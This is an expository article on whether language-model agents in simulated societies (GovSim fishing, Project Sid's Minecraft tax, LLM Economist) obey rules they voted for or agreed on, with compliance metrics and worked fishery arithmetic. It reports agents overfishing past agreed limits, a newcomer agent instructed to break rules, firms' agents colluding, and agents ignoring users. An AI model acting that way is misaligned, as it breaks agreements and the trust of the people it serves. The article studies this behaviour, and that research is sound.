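# Do language-model agents follow the rules their own group adopted?

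## What counts as following a rule the group adopted

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads a text description of a situation (the prompt), replies in text with an action, and sees the result. The program turns each reply into a move, such as catching ten tons of fish, putting items in a chest or voting for a proposal. Researchers build a simulated society by placing several agents in one environment, where each agent's moves change the situation the others face. In some of these societies, the agents also make their own rules. They vote on a tax rate, agree on a fishing limit in conversation, or elect a leader who comes with a plan. Whether they then pay the tax or keep to the limit is a separate question that takes some care to measure.

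Many of the experiments involve a common-pool resource, a stock, such as fish in a lake, that anyone can draw on and that shrinks if the group takes too much. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) follows the political scientist Elinor Ostrom in describing it as a resource where what one user removes is gone for the rest, and where limits on removal are very hard or even impossible to enforce. Users are therefore tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from others' restraint or payments without contributing their own share. If four fishers hold back and a fifth doesn't, the fifth still gets a fuller lake next month. Group members can also free-ride on a tax that pays into a shared fund, by benefiting from the fund without paying the tax.

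Several later studies reuse the fishing scenario from GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues presented in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, the simulator removes the fish and publishes each agent's catch, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. A run lasts twelve months but ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons.

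### How a group comes to have a rule

An adopted rule is one that the agents bound by it chose, by vote, by agreement in conversation or by electing its author. An imposed rule is one the experimenters wrote and gave to the agents. An experiment can contain both. In *Project Sid* (2024), which put agents in the video game Minecraft, the experimenters wrote a 20% tax into the society's initial constitution. The agents then voted on changes that a special election-manager agent had drafted from their comments, and the amended constitution took effect halfway through the experiment. Only tax payments after that point can show whether the agents followed a rule they had adopted, because the original tax was imposed.

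Agents can also vote every round. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes a short norm in ordinary language, the agents vote, and the simulator sends the winning norm to all of them word for word.

In GovSim, the agents talk after each month's catches are revealed, but they don't vote. Each agent then writes down what it needs to remember, and the "key memories" in its later prompts may include a note that the community agreed on a maximum of ten tons per person. This is looser than a vote because an agent that kept quiet during the talk may or may not count as having agreed.

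Faulkner and colleagues added elections to the same lake. Candidates write agendas, the other agents choose among them by plurality vote, and the winner's agenda goes into every agent's prompt when it decides how much to fish. Each agent still picks its own catch. Voters must choose an agenda as a whole. If it gives no number, nobody can check afterwards whether an agent followed it.

### Four ways a rule can bind

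The loosest way to apply a rule is to state it in the prompt. The agent reads that the group agreed on a limit of ten tons, but it faces no consequence if it takes twenty.

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two simulated firms repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, a setting in which language-model agents tend to divide the market between them. The researchers compared no governance, a written prohibition on collusion in the prompt, and a system that monitored public market outcomes and imposed penalties, with 90 runs of each across six combinations of models. The average collusion score fell from 3.1 without governance to 1.8 with penalties, and severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The written prohibition produced no reliable improvement. The researchers, not the agents, wrote the prohibition, and agents might respond differently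 to a rule they had voted for. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that agents will follow a rule just because it is in their prompt.

A companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), distinguishes norms from rules using a grammar from institutional theory. A norm states who must do what and under which conditions, and a rule also states the sanction for not complying. By that definition, many of the "rules" that agents adopt in these experiments are only norms, though "rule" is a convenient word for both.

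Even when agents obey a rule, they may not be doing so because the group adopted it. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so an agent may keep to ten tons simply because the number is in its prompt, and it might have done the same if the experimenters had put it there. The only way to tell is to compare how agents behave when the group adopts a rule and when the experimenters impose the same rule.

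When peers can see a breach, an agent faces more than the text of the rule. GovSim publishes every catch, so if an agent takes twenty tons, the others know before they next talk. In the version by Faulkner and colleagues, only the leader sees the individual catches straight after the harvest. The leader writes the report that the others read and can falsify it, so a breach that would be public in GovSim can stay hidden until the true figures become available in later rounds.

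A sanction penalizes an agent for breaking a rule, but the agent can still break it. Gupta and colleagues let agents punish one another, but the punisher also loses something.

Under automatic execution, the simulator applies the rule itself, so agents cannot disobey it. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the simulator runs every enacted law each round. If a law removes a member from the group, no agent can choose to ignore the removal.

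Research on multi-agent systems made this distinction well before language models. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, call enforcement "regimented" when it prevents agents from violating a norm and "regulated" when agents can violate it and then face consequences. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a station that can either put up a barrier that opens only for passengers with tickets or let everyone board and fine those who did not pay. If the barrier works, every passenger on the platform has a ticket, but this doesn't show what they would have done without it. Automatic execution therefore leaves no compliance to measure. Compliance is the match between what a rule requires of an agent and what that agent does, and the match is evidence about the agent only if it could have failed.

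Whether agents can break a rule written into code depends on how the code enforces it. If a program refuses any catch above ten tons, agents cannot disobey the limit, but if it allows the catch and then deducts a fine, they can still choose to break the rule, and an observer can count the breaches. Even a hard limit does not guarantee the result the group wanted. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) points out that when a norm concerns a physical state, a system can block a forbidden command but cannot rule out the forbidden state. For example, a simulator can enforce a catch limit perfectly and the lake can still run out of fish because the limit was too high.

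At the other extreme, GovSim's environment enforces none of the outcomes it scores, as *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) observes. This lack of enforcement is an advantage for studying compliance.

### Rules that never take effect

Some simulations of law-making end once the agents have voted. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents read a legal dilemma about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. Each proposes a rule, argues for it and votes. A winning proposal earns ten points and a tie earns five, and the game ends after five rounds. The researchers ran ten open models, both in groups of five copies and in a mixed group of ten. They measured how often agents voted for themselves, returned another agent's vote or switched sides. Agents returned a vote at 45% of opportunities in the same-model groups and 16% in the mixed ones. The mixed groups produced a clear winner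 in 90 of 120 rounds. The winning rules never applied to anyone, unlike in Nomic, the game that NomicLaw is named after, where players amend the rules and then have to play by them.

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a polity of 17 agents, including legislators, citizens and a prime minister, over ten sessions with budget crises and water shortages. The legislature passed 2 policies on average in its least constrained form, and 9 when it had both a charter of principles and an AI mediator. One of the bills passed was a temporary surtax on corporate profits, but none of the reported measures records whether anyone paid it. An index of power-seeking fell from 1.85 to 0.45 between the same two set-ups, but it only scans speeches, bills and media reports for self-serving language. The designers also wrote the charter themselves, put it into the agents' prompts and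 allowed the simulator to veto actions that violated it, so the charter was an imposed rule with automatic enforcement. Rehm makes much the same criticism of NomicLaw, where no rule is ever executed, and of *Democracy-in-Silico*, where elections have no executable consequence.

### Measuring compliance

Where a rule does take effect and an agent can break it, the right measure depends on what the rule regulates. For a tax it is a share:

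payment rate = amount paid ÷ amount held when the tax falls due

An observer compares the share of its items that an agent deposits with the legal rate. An agent that holds 50 items and deposits 8 has deposited 16%, or four fifths of what a 20% tax requires. *Project Sid* measures this share as the percentage of an agent's inventory that goes into a community chest. The average across agents can match the legal rate even when none of them follows the law. If one agent deposits 40% and another deposits nothing, the average is 20%.

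For a fishing limit the comparison is between catch and quota:

excess = catch − quota, counted as a breach when it is above zero

Gupta and colleagues define a violation this way in the mathematical version of their model, which compares each agent's harvest with a group threshold. In the language-model version, the adopted norm is a sentence, and the agents themselves judge in words whether someone has broken it. That may be closer to how people treat informal norms, but it gives an outside observer no fixed threshold for counting violations.

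For a code with many prohibitions, a rate is more useful:

violation rate = number of breaches ÷ number of actions the rule covers

A raw count of violations makes a busy agent look worse than an idle one, so violations should be divided by the number of actions the rule applied to. Dividing by all actions, including thousands that had nothing to do with the rule, would make almost any agent look compliant.

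GovSim's "over-usage" is the percentage of catches above the sustainable level, whatever limit the agents had agreed on, so it measures damage to the lake and is not a violation rate, though it looks like one. The say-do gap compares an agent's action with what that agent said it would do, so it doesn't measure whether agents follow the group's rule either.

### What one breach costs

The sustainable threshold is the largest total catch that leaves the stock able to regrow to its present size. Piatti and colleagues write it as

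f(t) = max { x : g · (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) }

where h(t) is the stock in month t, x the total catch and g the growth factor. In the fishery g is 2, so the threshold is half the stock. With 100 tons in the lake, five agents can take 50 tons between them, or 10 each, and find 100 tons again next month.

Suppose they have agreed on 10 tons each and one of them takes 20. The total catch is 60, so 40 tons remain and regrow to 80. The group can now sustainably catch half of that, 40 tons, so each share drops to 8 tons. If everyone now fishes at that level, the stock stays at 80. The violator gains 10 tons once and loses 2 tons in every later month. The other four gain nothing and lose the same 2 tons a month.

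| Months left after the breach | Violator, compared with everyone complying | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 tons | 0 |
| 2 | +6 tons | −4 tons |
| 5 | 0 | −10 tons |
| 11 | −12 tons | −22 tons |

Breaking the rule increases the violator's total catch only if fewer than five months remain. In a twelve-month run, a violation in the first month reduces that total by 12 tons, while one in the last month increases it because no later losses follow. GovSim's fishery instructions mention income "over many months" but don't say which month is the last, so an agent there cannot work out when breaking the rule would start to increase its total catch.

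All of this assumes that the group never rebuilds the stock, but it could do so in one month. If all five agents take 6 tons that month, they remove 30 of the 80 tons, and the remaining 50 regrow to 100. Each agent gives up 4 tons once. The four who complied lose much less than they would if the stock stayed low, but the violator stays 6 tons ahead however long the run lasts. Rebuilding therefore removes the violator's long-run loss, and the group would need a sanction worth more than 6 tons to make the violation a net loss again.

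### Why a surviving lake does not show compliance

The main measure in many fishery experiments is the survival rate, the share of simulation runs in which the shared resource lasts to the final round. Although it is a good measure of whether the group avoided depleting the resource, it is a poor measure of whether anyone followed the rule.

If a group of five agents adopts a monthly quota of 6 tons each and every agent then takes 9 each month, the violation rate is 100%. The lake still survives indefinitely, because the agents remove 45 tons and the remaining 55 regrow to the full 100. This case is plausible, since Piatti and colleagues found that some models, including GPT-4-turbo, argued for limits below what the lake could sustain.

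If the group adopts a rule of 12 tons each and every agent follows it exactly, the lake is still empty by the end of the third month. The agents take 60 tons in the first month and leave 40, which regrow to 80. In the second month they take 60 again and leave 20, which regrow to 40. In the third month they ask for 60 tons, but the lake has only 40, so they take everything.

Scholars of international law have long had a similar problem with treaties. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (2014) separates compliance from effectiveness, which is whether a law has changed what a state does. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, judge the depth of a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty can have excellent compliance because it requires very little. Likewise,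 if no agent would have taken more than 9 tons of fish, a quota of 10 will show perfect compliance but change nothing, and the only way to find that out is to run the same lake scenario without the quota.

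## Project Sid: paying a voted tax in Minecraft

The tax experiment in *Project Sid* meets the two basic requirements for studying compliance because the law took effect and any agent could ignore it. No program removed items from an agent's inventory. To pay, an agent had to go to a community chest and put items in, and it chose how many. The experiment dates from 2024 and used GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, so its numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Its design still matters because the same 9% payment can be strong or weak evidence that agents follow the law, depending on what they read, what they stood to lose and who chose the percentage.

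### The villagers

Altera, the company that ran the experiment, wanted to build "digital humans" and used Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, craft tools and talk, to see how large groups of them would behave. Each agent had ten modules running at once, for jobs such as remembering, setting goals, talking and working out how other agents felt. A central module called the cognitive controller received a condensed version of the others' output, made the main decisions and sent them to the other modules. The designers added it because agents with separate modules for speech and action kept contradicting themselves. In their example, one agent asks another for a pickaxe, and the second replies "Sure thing!" while a different module sends it off exploring. The same fault might have led an agent to praise the tax and then wander away from the chest, so the controller probably helped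 with tax payments too.

The village had 29 agents. Twenty-five were constituents, who paid the tax and voted. Three were influencers, who campaigned either for or against taxation, depending on the run. The last was an election manager, which the designers placed far from the village and told not to act in the game.

The appendix to *Project Sid* includes one example of each type. The sample constituent, Builder_Axel, has four traits: it is a builder, can construct and repair buildings, can get materials from miners and crafters, and can buy them from the merchant. It starts with 60 items (20 planks, 10 logs and 30 stone), so a 20% tax on its starting inventory comes to 12 items. Its traits don't mention taxes or give it any reason to want to keep its stone.

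The influencers, by contrast, have firm opinions. Thorin, a warrior and community leader, thinks that the village is flourishing, that the 20% tax is "incredibly high" and that the rate should be around 5–10%. Lira, a miner, wants a rate of at least 25% and stricter enforcement, and thinks not paying is extremely selfish. Both have instructions to approach other agents and argue their case.

### Ten tax seasons in twenty minutes

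Each run lasted 20 minutes. A tax season began every two minutes, and agents received a signal to deposit items in the chest within a 20-second window. There were five seasons before the constitution changed and five after.

| Minute | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Five tax seasons under the original 20% law |
| 5 | Constituents and influencers commented on the constitution |
| 6 | The election manager turned the comments into amendments |
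| 7 | Constituents voted on each amendment |
| 8 | The tally and the rewriting of the constitution were complete |
| 10 | All agents received the new text |
| 10–20 | Five tax seasons under the new text |

The prompt for comments included each agent's traits, recent notes and goal, along with the current constitution. Each agent then had to answer what it thought of the constitution, what should change, what limited the agent and what would benefit the community. These questions invite complaints, since even an agent content with the 20% rate had to answer "What should change?"

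The election manager's prompt described it as "essentially a legislator" and instructed it to write a few amendments that reflected all the opinions it had received. Influencers couldn't vote, but the manager received their comments along with everyone else's. They could therefore affect the outcome both by persuading voters and by suggesting a specific number for the manager to put on the ballot.

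Constituents answered yes, no or abstain for each amendment. Their prompts required them to leave out their reasoning, so the ballots don't show why anyone wanted a lower tax. Because each amendment had its own vote, two incompatible ones could both pass. One model call then listed the amendments that had passed, and another rewrote the constitution to include them. The second call had instructions to keep the changes coherent and about as long as the existing laws, and nobody voted on the final wording.

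The agents received the law's new wording two minutes after it was ready. At least one tax season fell between the vote and the new text, while agents still had the old law. If agents who had just voted for a lower rate started paying less in that season, the vote itself would have changed their behavior. The paper's discussion doesn't compare that season with the ones before the vote.

### What they paid

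During the first ten minutes, constituents deposited about 20% of their inventory on average, as the law required. Project Sid concludes that constituents follow laws "despite the presence of influencers". This was a weaker test than the quote suggests, because Thorin was told to win support for a lower rate but was not told to urge anyone to break the existing law, and Lira's instructions encouraged paying.

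The best-documented change comes from a single run with anti-tax influencers. The new constitution set the rate at 5–10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. At those averages, an agent with 60 items, like Builder_Axel, would deposit five or six instead of twelve. Payments rose in the runs with pro-tax influencers, but the paper's text gives no figure for the increase.

The 9% average is near the top of the legal range. An agent that wanted to keep as much as it legally could would have paid 5%, so the constituents as a group were not trying to minimize their tax. This is some evidence against calculated self-interest, and it is consistent with agents reading the range and picking a number that looks reasonable.

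The designers put the exact phrase "around 5–10%" in the configuration of Thorin, one of the influencers, and the same range ended up in the law. The constituents voted on the new rate, so it counts as an adopted rule by the definition used here, but it is hard to call it the villagers' own idea. The experiment is better evidence that three determined campaigners can sway 25 voters than that agents can work out a tax rate for themselves.

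These voters may have been easy to persuade. *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, a BBC Science Focus retrospective on the project, describes groups of agents falling into endless loops of polite agreement until Altera added mechanisms to break them. Altera also found that agents too attached to their own goals failed at tasks that needed collaboration, so it changed the design to make them pay attention to social influence. This change in effect made the agents easier to persuade before Altera measured how well persuasion worked.

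### The frozen constitution

Thorin and the other influencers had spent ten minutes telling everyone that taxes were too high. To test whether this alone had lowered payments, the designers ran a version in which agents still gave feedback and the process still produced amendments, but the constitution never changed. Payments stayed constant in this version.

This is the most informative comparison in the experiment. Agents in the frozen anti-tax runs had presumably heard the same arguments as agents in the runs where the law changed, yet they kept paying at the old rate. This makes direct persuasion an unlikely explanation for the drop. It also counts against a general drift over time, such as agents paying less as they got busier. The text of the law seems to have determined how much agents deposited, whatever they thought of the tax.

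That is good evidence that the agents complied with a written law. We would also expect it from a model that does whatever its instructions specify. Separating the two explanations would require an arm that imposed the new rate without a vote, and the experiment had none.

The paper prints the prompts for commenting, drafting, voting, tallying and rewriting, but not the one for payment. The commenting prompt includes the constitution and an instruction to "consider the boundaries and possible consequences of your actions". If agents saw a similar line when they decided how many items to deposit, the experimenters were reminding them to obey, and the payments would be weaker evidence of how agents treat laws than if they had seen only the law and a signal that tax season had begun.

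### The reduced architecture

In a third condition, the constitution could change, but the agents had only three modules: memory, skill execution (which carries out actions in the game) and the cognitive controller. They lacked the modules for social awareness and for setting goals, among others. Payments rose after the constitutional change in both the pro-tax and the anti-tax runs.

The designers take this to mean that influence spreads among constituents only when the missing modules are present. That may well be right, but the result is hard to use as evidence about compliance because the paper doesn't report the tax rates that agents without those modules ended up with. If the anti-tax influencers persuaded no one and the new constitution raised the tax to, say, 25%, agents that then paid more were obeying the law, but if it cut the tax to 10%, they were ignoring it.

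The frozen-constitution runs don't have this problem because the legal rate in them is known: it stayed at 20%.

### Behind the averages

The designers ran each of the three conditions four times with each kind of influencer, for 24 runs in total. Four runs per combination is a small sample. The 25 taxpayers in each village shared a model, read the same constitution and talked to one another, so they were not independent tests of whether agents pay taxes. One odd amendment could shift the payments of an entire village.

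For two of the runs, one with anti-tax and one with pro-tax influencers, the paper plots a separate line for each constituent as well as the average. The separate lines matter because an average within the legal range can hide widespread disobedience. If nine agents kept paying 20% after the change and the other sixteen paid 2.8%, the average would be 9% with no agent inside the legal range. The 95% confidence interval, roughly 5.5% to 12.5%, wouldn't reveal this because it describes uncertainty about the mean, not the spread of the agents.

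Readers can look for such a split in the individual lines for those two runs. But the paper doesn't give the numbers behind the lines or say how many constituents paid less than the law required, a count needed to calculate a compliance rate. The charts that combine four runs have no individual lines. Their confidence intervals show how much the village averages differed, so the intervals could be very narrow even if a third of the agents in every village evaded the tax.

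The paper also doesn't connect any agent's vote to its later payment. The eight runs with full agents and an amendable constitution contained 200 constituents, each of which cast votes and then had five chances to pay. Matching the two records would show whether agents that voted against a tax rise paid it anyway. An agent that pays a 25% tax it voted against is following the group's rule despite its own stated preference, while one that voted for the tax might just be doing what it already favored.

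A payment below the legal rate wouldn't always be a refusal. Between tax seasons, most agents were scattered around the map gathering resources, and they had only 20 seconds to make a deposit when a season began. The designers list poor spatial reasoning and navigation among the agents' main weaknesses. An agent that got stuck on the way to the chest would look the same in the payment data as one that decided to keep everything.

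### Why evasion may have had little appeal

The signal at the start of each season reminded agents that the tax was due, so they only had to decide whether to respond and how much to put in. Going to the chest is therefore weak evidence that they respected the law. The amount they put in is stronger evidence, because it followed changes in the legal rate.

The designers left out police because agents that enforce laws would have been complicated to build. In several runs, a constituent working as a guard chose to stand by the chests anyway. It is unclear whether other agents saw this as supervision, but the guard had no official power to punish anyone. The lack of police makes the payments somewhat more impressive, because agents faced no fine or arrest for not paying.

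On the other hand, the agents had little to gain by keeping their items. The tax was steep. An agent that started with 60 items, gathered nothing and paid 20% in each of five seasons would have fewer than 20 left after ten minutes. A human player saving stone for a house would resent that, but the designers write that their agents lack robust innate drives "such as survival, curiosity, community". If an agent doesn't much want its stone, handing over a fifth of it is not a sacrifice, and the experiment can't show what the agent would do if obeying the law required one.

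The paper also doesn't describe any use for the taxes collected in the chest, such as building a wall or stocking a shared food supply, so agents had no obvious way to free-ride. The experiment tested whether agents hand over a percentage when a law requires it, mostly without the conflict between private gain and shared benefit that makes real taxes hard to collect.

Altera's agents didn't always do what people asked, so their paying the tax was not quite inevitable. When the public got access to Altera's Minecraft servers, users found the agents frustratingly independent, according to BBC Science Focus. Robert Yang, who led the team, recalled agents saying they wanted to do their own thing and running away. But the public servers were not running the tax experiment, and a player asking for a favor is very different from a constitution and an official signal.

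More recent agents have faced shortages that would make for a harder test of whether agents follow their own rules. *Agents in Games* (2026), from the research lab of the start-up investor Y Combinator, describes 50 agents that spent three hours in a survival world with the goal of building a thriving civilization. They ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more capable model than Project Sid's. Food ran short, and the agents set up written rules, permits and a ration ledger. An agent named Ines approved individual withdrawals, including a single cooked cod for an agent whose food level had dropped to 3 and who would obviously have benefited from taking a second.

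The agents in that world didn't clearly adopt their rules in the sense used here. Ada, the first name in the agent directory, became leader by default and wrote the main plans. A good measure of compliance could compare a list of approved withdrawals with a list of what left the chests. According to Ada's instructions, a log of who had picked up food wasn't enough, and someone should confirm that the intended recipient had eaten it.

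### An elected planner and a tax nobody can evade

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) also combines elections and taxes, but its taxpayers cannot disobey. Its main experiments simulate up to 100 workers with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker has a skill level, which sets its hourly earnings, and a short biography based on US census statistics. It chooses how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week. Another agent, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket.

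In the version with elections, each candidate for planner publishes a platform and a specific tax schedule. The workers elect one by majority vote every tax year, so the winner's schedule is a rule the group adopted.

The simulator then collects the tax. Its algorithm multiplies each worker's hours by its skill to get an income, applies the planner's rates, adds up the proceeds and returns an equal share to every worker:

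final income = skill × hours − tax + (total tax ÷ number of workers)

In this setup, a worker controls only its hours. The tax is collected automatically, without the worker declaring income or handing over money, so the payment rate equals the legal rate in every run.

A worker can still reduce its tax by working less. If it earns $50 an hour and faces a flat 30% tax, it pays $600 for a 40-hour week and $450 for a 30-hour week. It pays 30% of its earnings either way, so it has broken no rule. Tax lawyers would call this avoidance rather than evasion. A worker can even free-ride legally, since one that works no hours pays nothing and still receives a full share of everyone else's taxes.

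Karten and colleagues didn't see workers withdraw in large numbers. In the experiments without elections, the distribution of income before tax stayed stable over 6,000 steps, while the planner's policy moved about 15% of workers into lower brackets after tax. The workers were following hints about how to raise a score rather than acting out of civic duty. Their prompts tell them how their last change in hours affected their utility, a score that rises with income and falls with hours worked, and can add that they should therefore work more.

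The workers' biographies include the kind of motive that Builder_Axel lacked. One worker is an entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as "a punishment for success". Another, a teacher, regards taxes as a civic duty. In one version of the simulation, workers also judge whether they are satisfied with the tax policy, and dissatisfaction lowers their utility. The entrepreneur can therefore be unhappy about the tax, work fewer hours and vote for someone else. But the simulator doesn't allow evasion, so it can't test whether the entrepreneur would evade the tax.

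In a society of three workers, two repeatedly elected each other as planner and kept their own utility at around 8,000, while the third's stayed about 25% lower. The outvoted worker had an obvious reason to stop paying the tax but no way to do so. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and the tax schedule changed too.

With a modest change to the simulation, workers could report their own incomes, and the simulator could tax the reported income while recording the true one. The difference between the two would directly measure each worker's evasion, and a researcher could compare the outvoted worker with the two who kept winning the votes.

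## GovSim: keeping to catch limits agreed in conversation

A GovSim agent gives up a thousand dollars for each ton of fish it chooses not to catch, and its prompt sets the goal of optimizing its long-run income. The Minecraft villagers who paid their tax had little use for their stone, so GovSim is a harder test of whether agents keep to a rule.

Most of the published numbers measure the state of the lake, not whether agents kept their agreements. Better evidence on compliance comes from experiments that removed or disrupted the conversations, and from the few transcripts that include the next month's catches.

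### From a conversation to the next catch

The standard group consists of John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, five agents running on the same model. In the first month, each agent reads the rules and a single memory, that the lake holds 100 tons. It then reasons step by step and requests a catch between 0 and 100 tons. If the five requests add up to more fish than the lake holds, the simulator hands out the fish at random, one unit at a time. An agent can therefore catch less than it requested, so its request is better evidence of what it meant to do than its catch.

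The agents then meet in a group chat, which a scripted "mayor" opens by reading out everyone's catch. Each speaker decides what to say, whether to end the conversation and who should speak next. For example, an agent that wants an explanation from Luke can name him next.

After this chat, the agreement is recorded only in the notes that agents write for their own later prompts. Each agent receives the full conversation and is told to write one sentence about it "from your own perspective". In Piatti and colleagues' printed sample, John's note about the ten-ton limit appears beside a reminder to think about a lake conservation fund that Jack had proposed. John then draws general insights from the notes in response to another prompt.

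The five agents could thus remember the agreement differently, and an agent that overfishes may have failed to write the limit down. Plain obedience is also a weaker explanation for keeping to the limit than it was in *Project Sid*, because the limit reaches an agent as its own note about what the community decided, below rules that tell it to pursue income. Obedience is still possible, since a number in a prompt can sway a model wherever it came from.

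### Collapse before anyone spoke

Piatti and colleagues' 2024 experiments used three settings with the same arithmetic: the lake, a pasture where shepherds graze sheep, and a river that factories pollute. They ran each model five times in each setting. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%).

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
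| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

Runs with the other eight models in the main comparison never reached the twelfth month and lasted between 1.0 and 1.8 months on average. GPT-4o's fish stock never collapsed, which the pooled 53.3% does not show. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because agents only have to think about fish, while shepherds have to relate sheep to grass.

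A GovSim run that ends in the first month provides no evidence about compliance, because the agents harvest before their first conversation and so have no agreed limit to break. Most of the failures GovSim is known for ended in the first month, and they show how much the models take without an agreement.

The runs that survived are more informative but also incomplete. In the fishery, each GPT-4o agent caught about 71 tons over the year, or roughly 6 a month, when it could have sustainably caught 10. Only about one catch in 300 exceeded the sustainable level. Piatti and colleagues report that most conversations settled on limits at or below that level, which is consistent with these catches. But they don't list each month's limit, so their report doesn't show how often agents exceeded it. Someone could calculate that rate from the team's full released results by comparing each agreed limit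 with the five catches that followed.

### What talking changed

Piatti and colleagues then removed the conversation for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Without it, agents overused the resource by 22% more. This figure is a rise in percentage points in the share of catches above the sustainable level, since averaging the published results for each model and setting gives about the same difference.

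In the fishery, that share rose from 0.35% to 31.7% for GPT-4o and from 0.5% to 11.3% for GPT-4-turbo. Yet with or without conversation, the fish stock lasted all twelve months for both models, presumably because some agents' restraint made up for others' large catches. Across all settings, survival time was only about a month shorter without conversation, which could easily be chance.

This is the best statistical evidence in GovSim that agreements restrain agents, but some of the restraint might come from agents knowing that their catches will be made public. The mayor reads out the catches at the start of the chat, so canceling the chat could also have hidden who took what.

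The agents hardly ever threatened one another. GPT-4-turbo labeled 54% of their messages as negotiation, 45% as information and 1% as relational, which covers excuses and punishment. (One of the researchers checked 100 messages by hand and agreed with 72% of the model's finer labels.) When an agent took far more than the limit, the others expressed concern, and the overfishing agent usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share. This is Piatti and colleagues' impression from reading the dialogues, not a count of cases. If it is right, these agents weren't openly contesting the limit, so their overfishing looks more like a breach of the rule than a disagreement about it.

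### A newcomer with instructions to break the rules

In another experiment, four agents had three months to settle into a sustainable pattern before a fifth joined, which had made no agreements with them and didn't know what had happened. The fifth agent's prompt described a newcomer who wants to expand a fishing business, doesn't care if the lake has no fish in the future and is "willing to take risks and break the rules". The other four agents' prompts were also changed to say that they cared about their village and its people, so the newcomer wasn't the only difference from the ordinary runs.

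Survival fell from eight runs in fifteen (53.3%) to five (33.3%). All five fishery runs lasted the full year, but no pasture or river run survived. The pasture runs lasted 4.4 months on average and the river runs 3.4, which left the villagers little or no time to respond to the newcomer's first harvest.

Just before one fishery conversation, the newcomer, Luke, had taken 40 tons of the group's total of 80. John cited the figure, reminded everyone of their agreement to keep the lake sustainable and asked Luke to consider a different strategy. Luke admitted to having been "more aggressive" and offered to discuss a plan that worked for everyone. The printed excerpt ends there, but Piatti and colleagues also chart a run in which the newcomer made a large catch in month four and much smaller ones afterwards.

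Luke's 40-ton catch didn't violate a rule that Luke had adopted. More interestingly, a newcomer explicitly instructed to break rules sometimes began following the limit after a conversation, without the threat of a fine or expulsion. A model that only followed its role description would have kept overfishing. But the villagers' objections also appeared in the newcomer's prompt, after the role description, so a general tendency to agree with the last speaker could produce the same behavior. Depletion may have helped too, because after a harvest of 80 tons the lake regrows to only 40, and nobody can take another 40 without emptying it.

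### Luke's twenty tons

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiments with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as in the original paper. It also tested groups that mixed different models. For one of those runs, it reports both a conversation in which the agents agree on a numerical catch limit and the catches that followed, which the original paper does not do for any run.

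John, Kate, Jack and Emma ran on DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model, and Luke ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small one. In the first month Luke took 20 tons and the others took 10 each. When John asked why, Luke said that 20 had seemed a good balance between a large catch and leaving enough fish, and suggested that the group set a limit. Kate proposed 10 tons each, and Emma, Jack and John agreed.

| | John | Kate | Jack | Emma | Luke | Total | Lake before harvest |
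|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Agreed limit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | |
| Month 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 46 | 80 |

Nobody broke the limit, and Luke halved its catch. As a record of compliance, that is five out of five.

However, the agreed limit was too high. Kate reasoned that catching 10 tons each would leave 50, which would double to 100. That is true of a full lake, but after Luke's first harvest the lake held only 80 tons, and the sustainable share was 8. Four of the five agents therefore overfished while keeping to their agreement. If all five had kept taking 10 tons, the lake would have been empty in the fourth month.

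All three runs with this mix of models lasted the full year, with an average catch of about 8 tons per agent per month. Curvo and colleagues observe that the stronger agents reduced their catches when that was necessary to sustain the fish stock. Emma's catch of 6 tons in the second month may be an early example of this. The group survived because its agents took less than their first agreement allowed, whether they negotiated a lower limit later or held back on their own.

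Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent did much worse, even though GPT-4-turbo had a perfect score in a group of its own. Their runs lasted 3.7 months on average, and each agent caught about 32 tons. Here too, GPT-4o-mini cut its catch after the first conversation. A group that caught 60 tons in month one and then kept strictly to 10 tons per agent each month would collapse in month four, with 36 tons per agent. The actual results are similar, so these agents may also have kept to a limit they should have lowered, but Curvo and colleagues don't report what limits they agreed on.

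Persuasion was also less effective at preventing collapse when the group had more weak agents. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, the weaker pair still reduced their catches after talking, but only one run in three survived. With three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake collapsed almost immediately.

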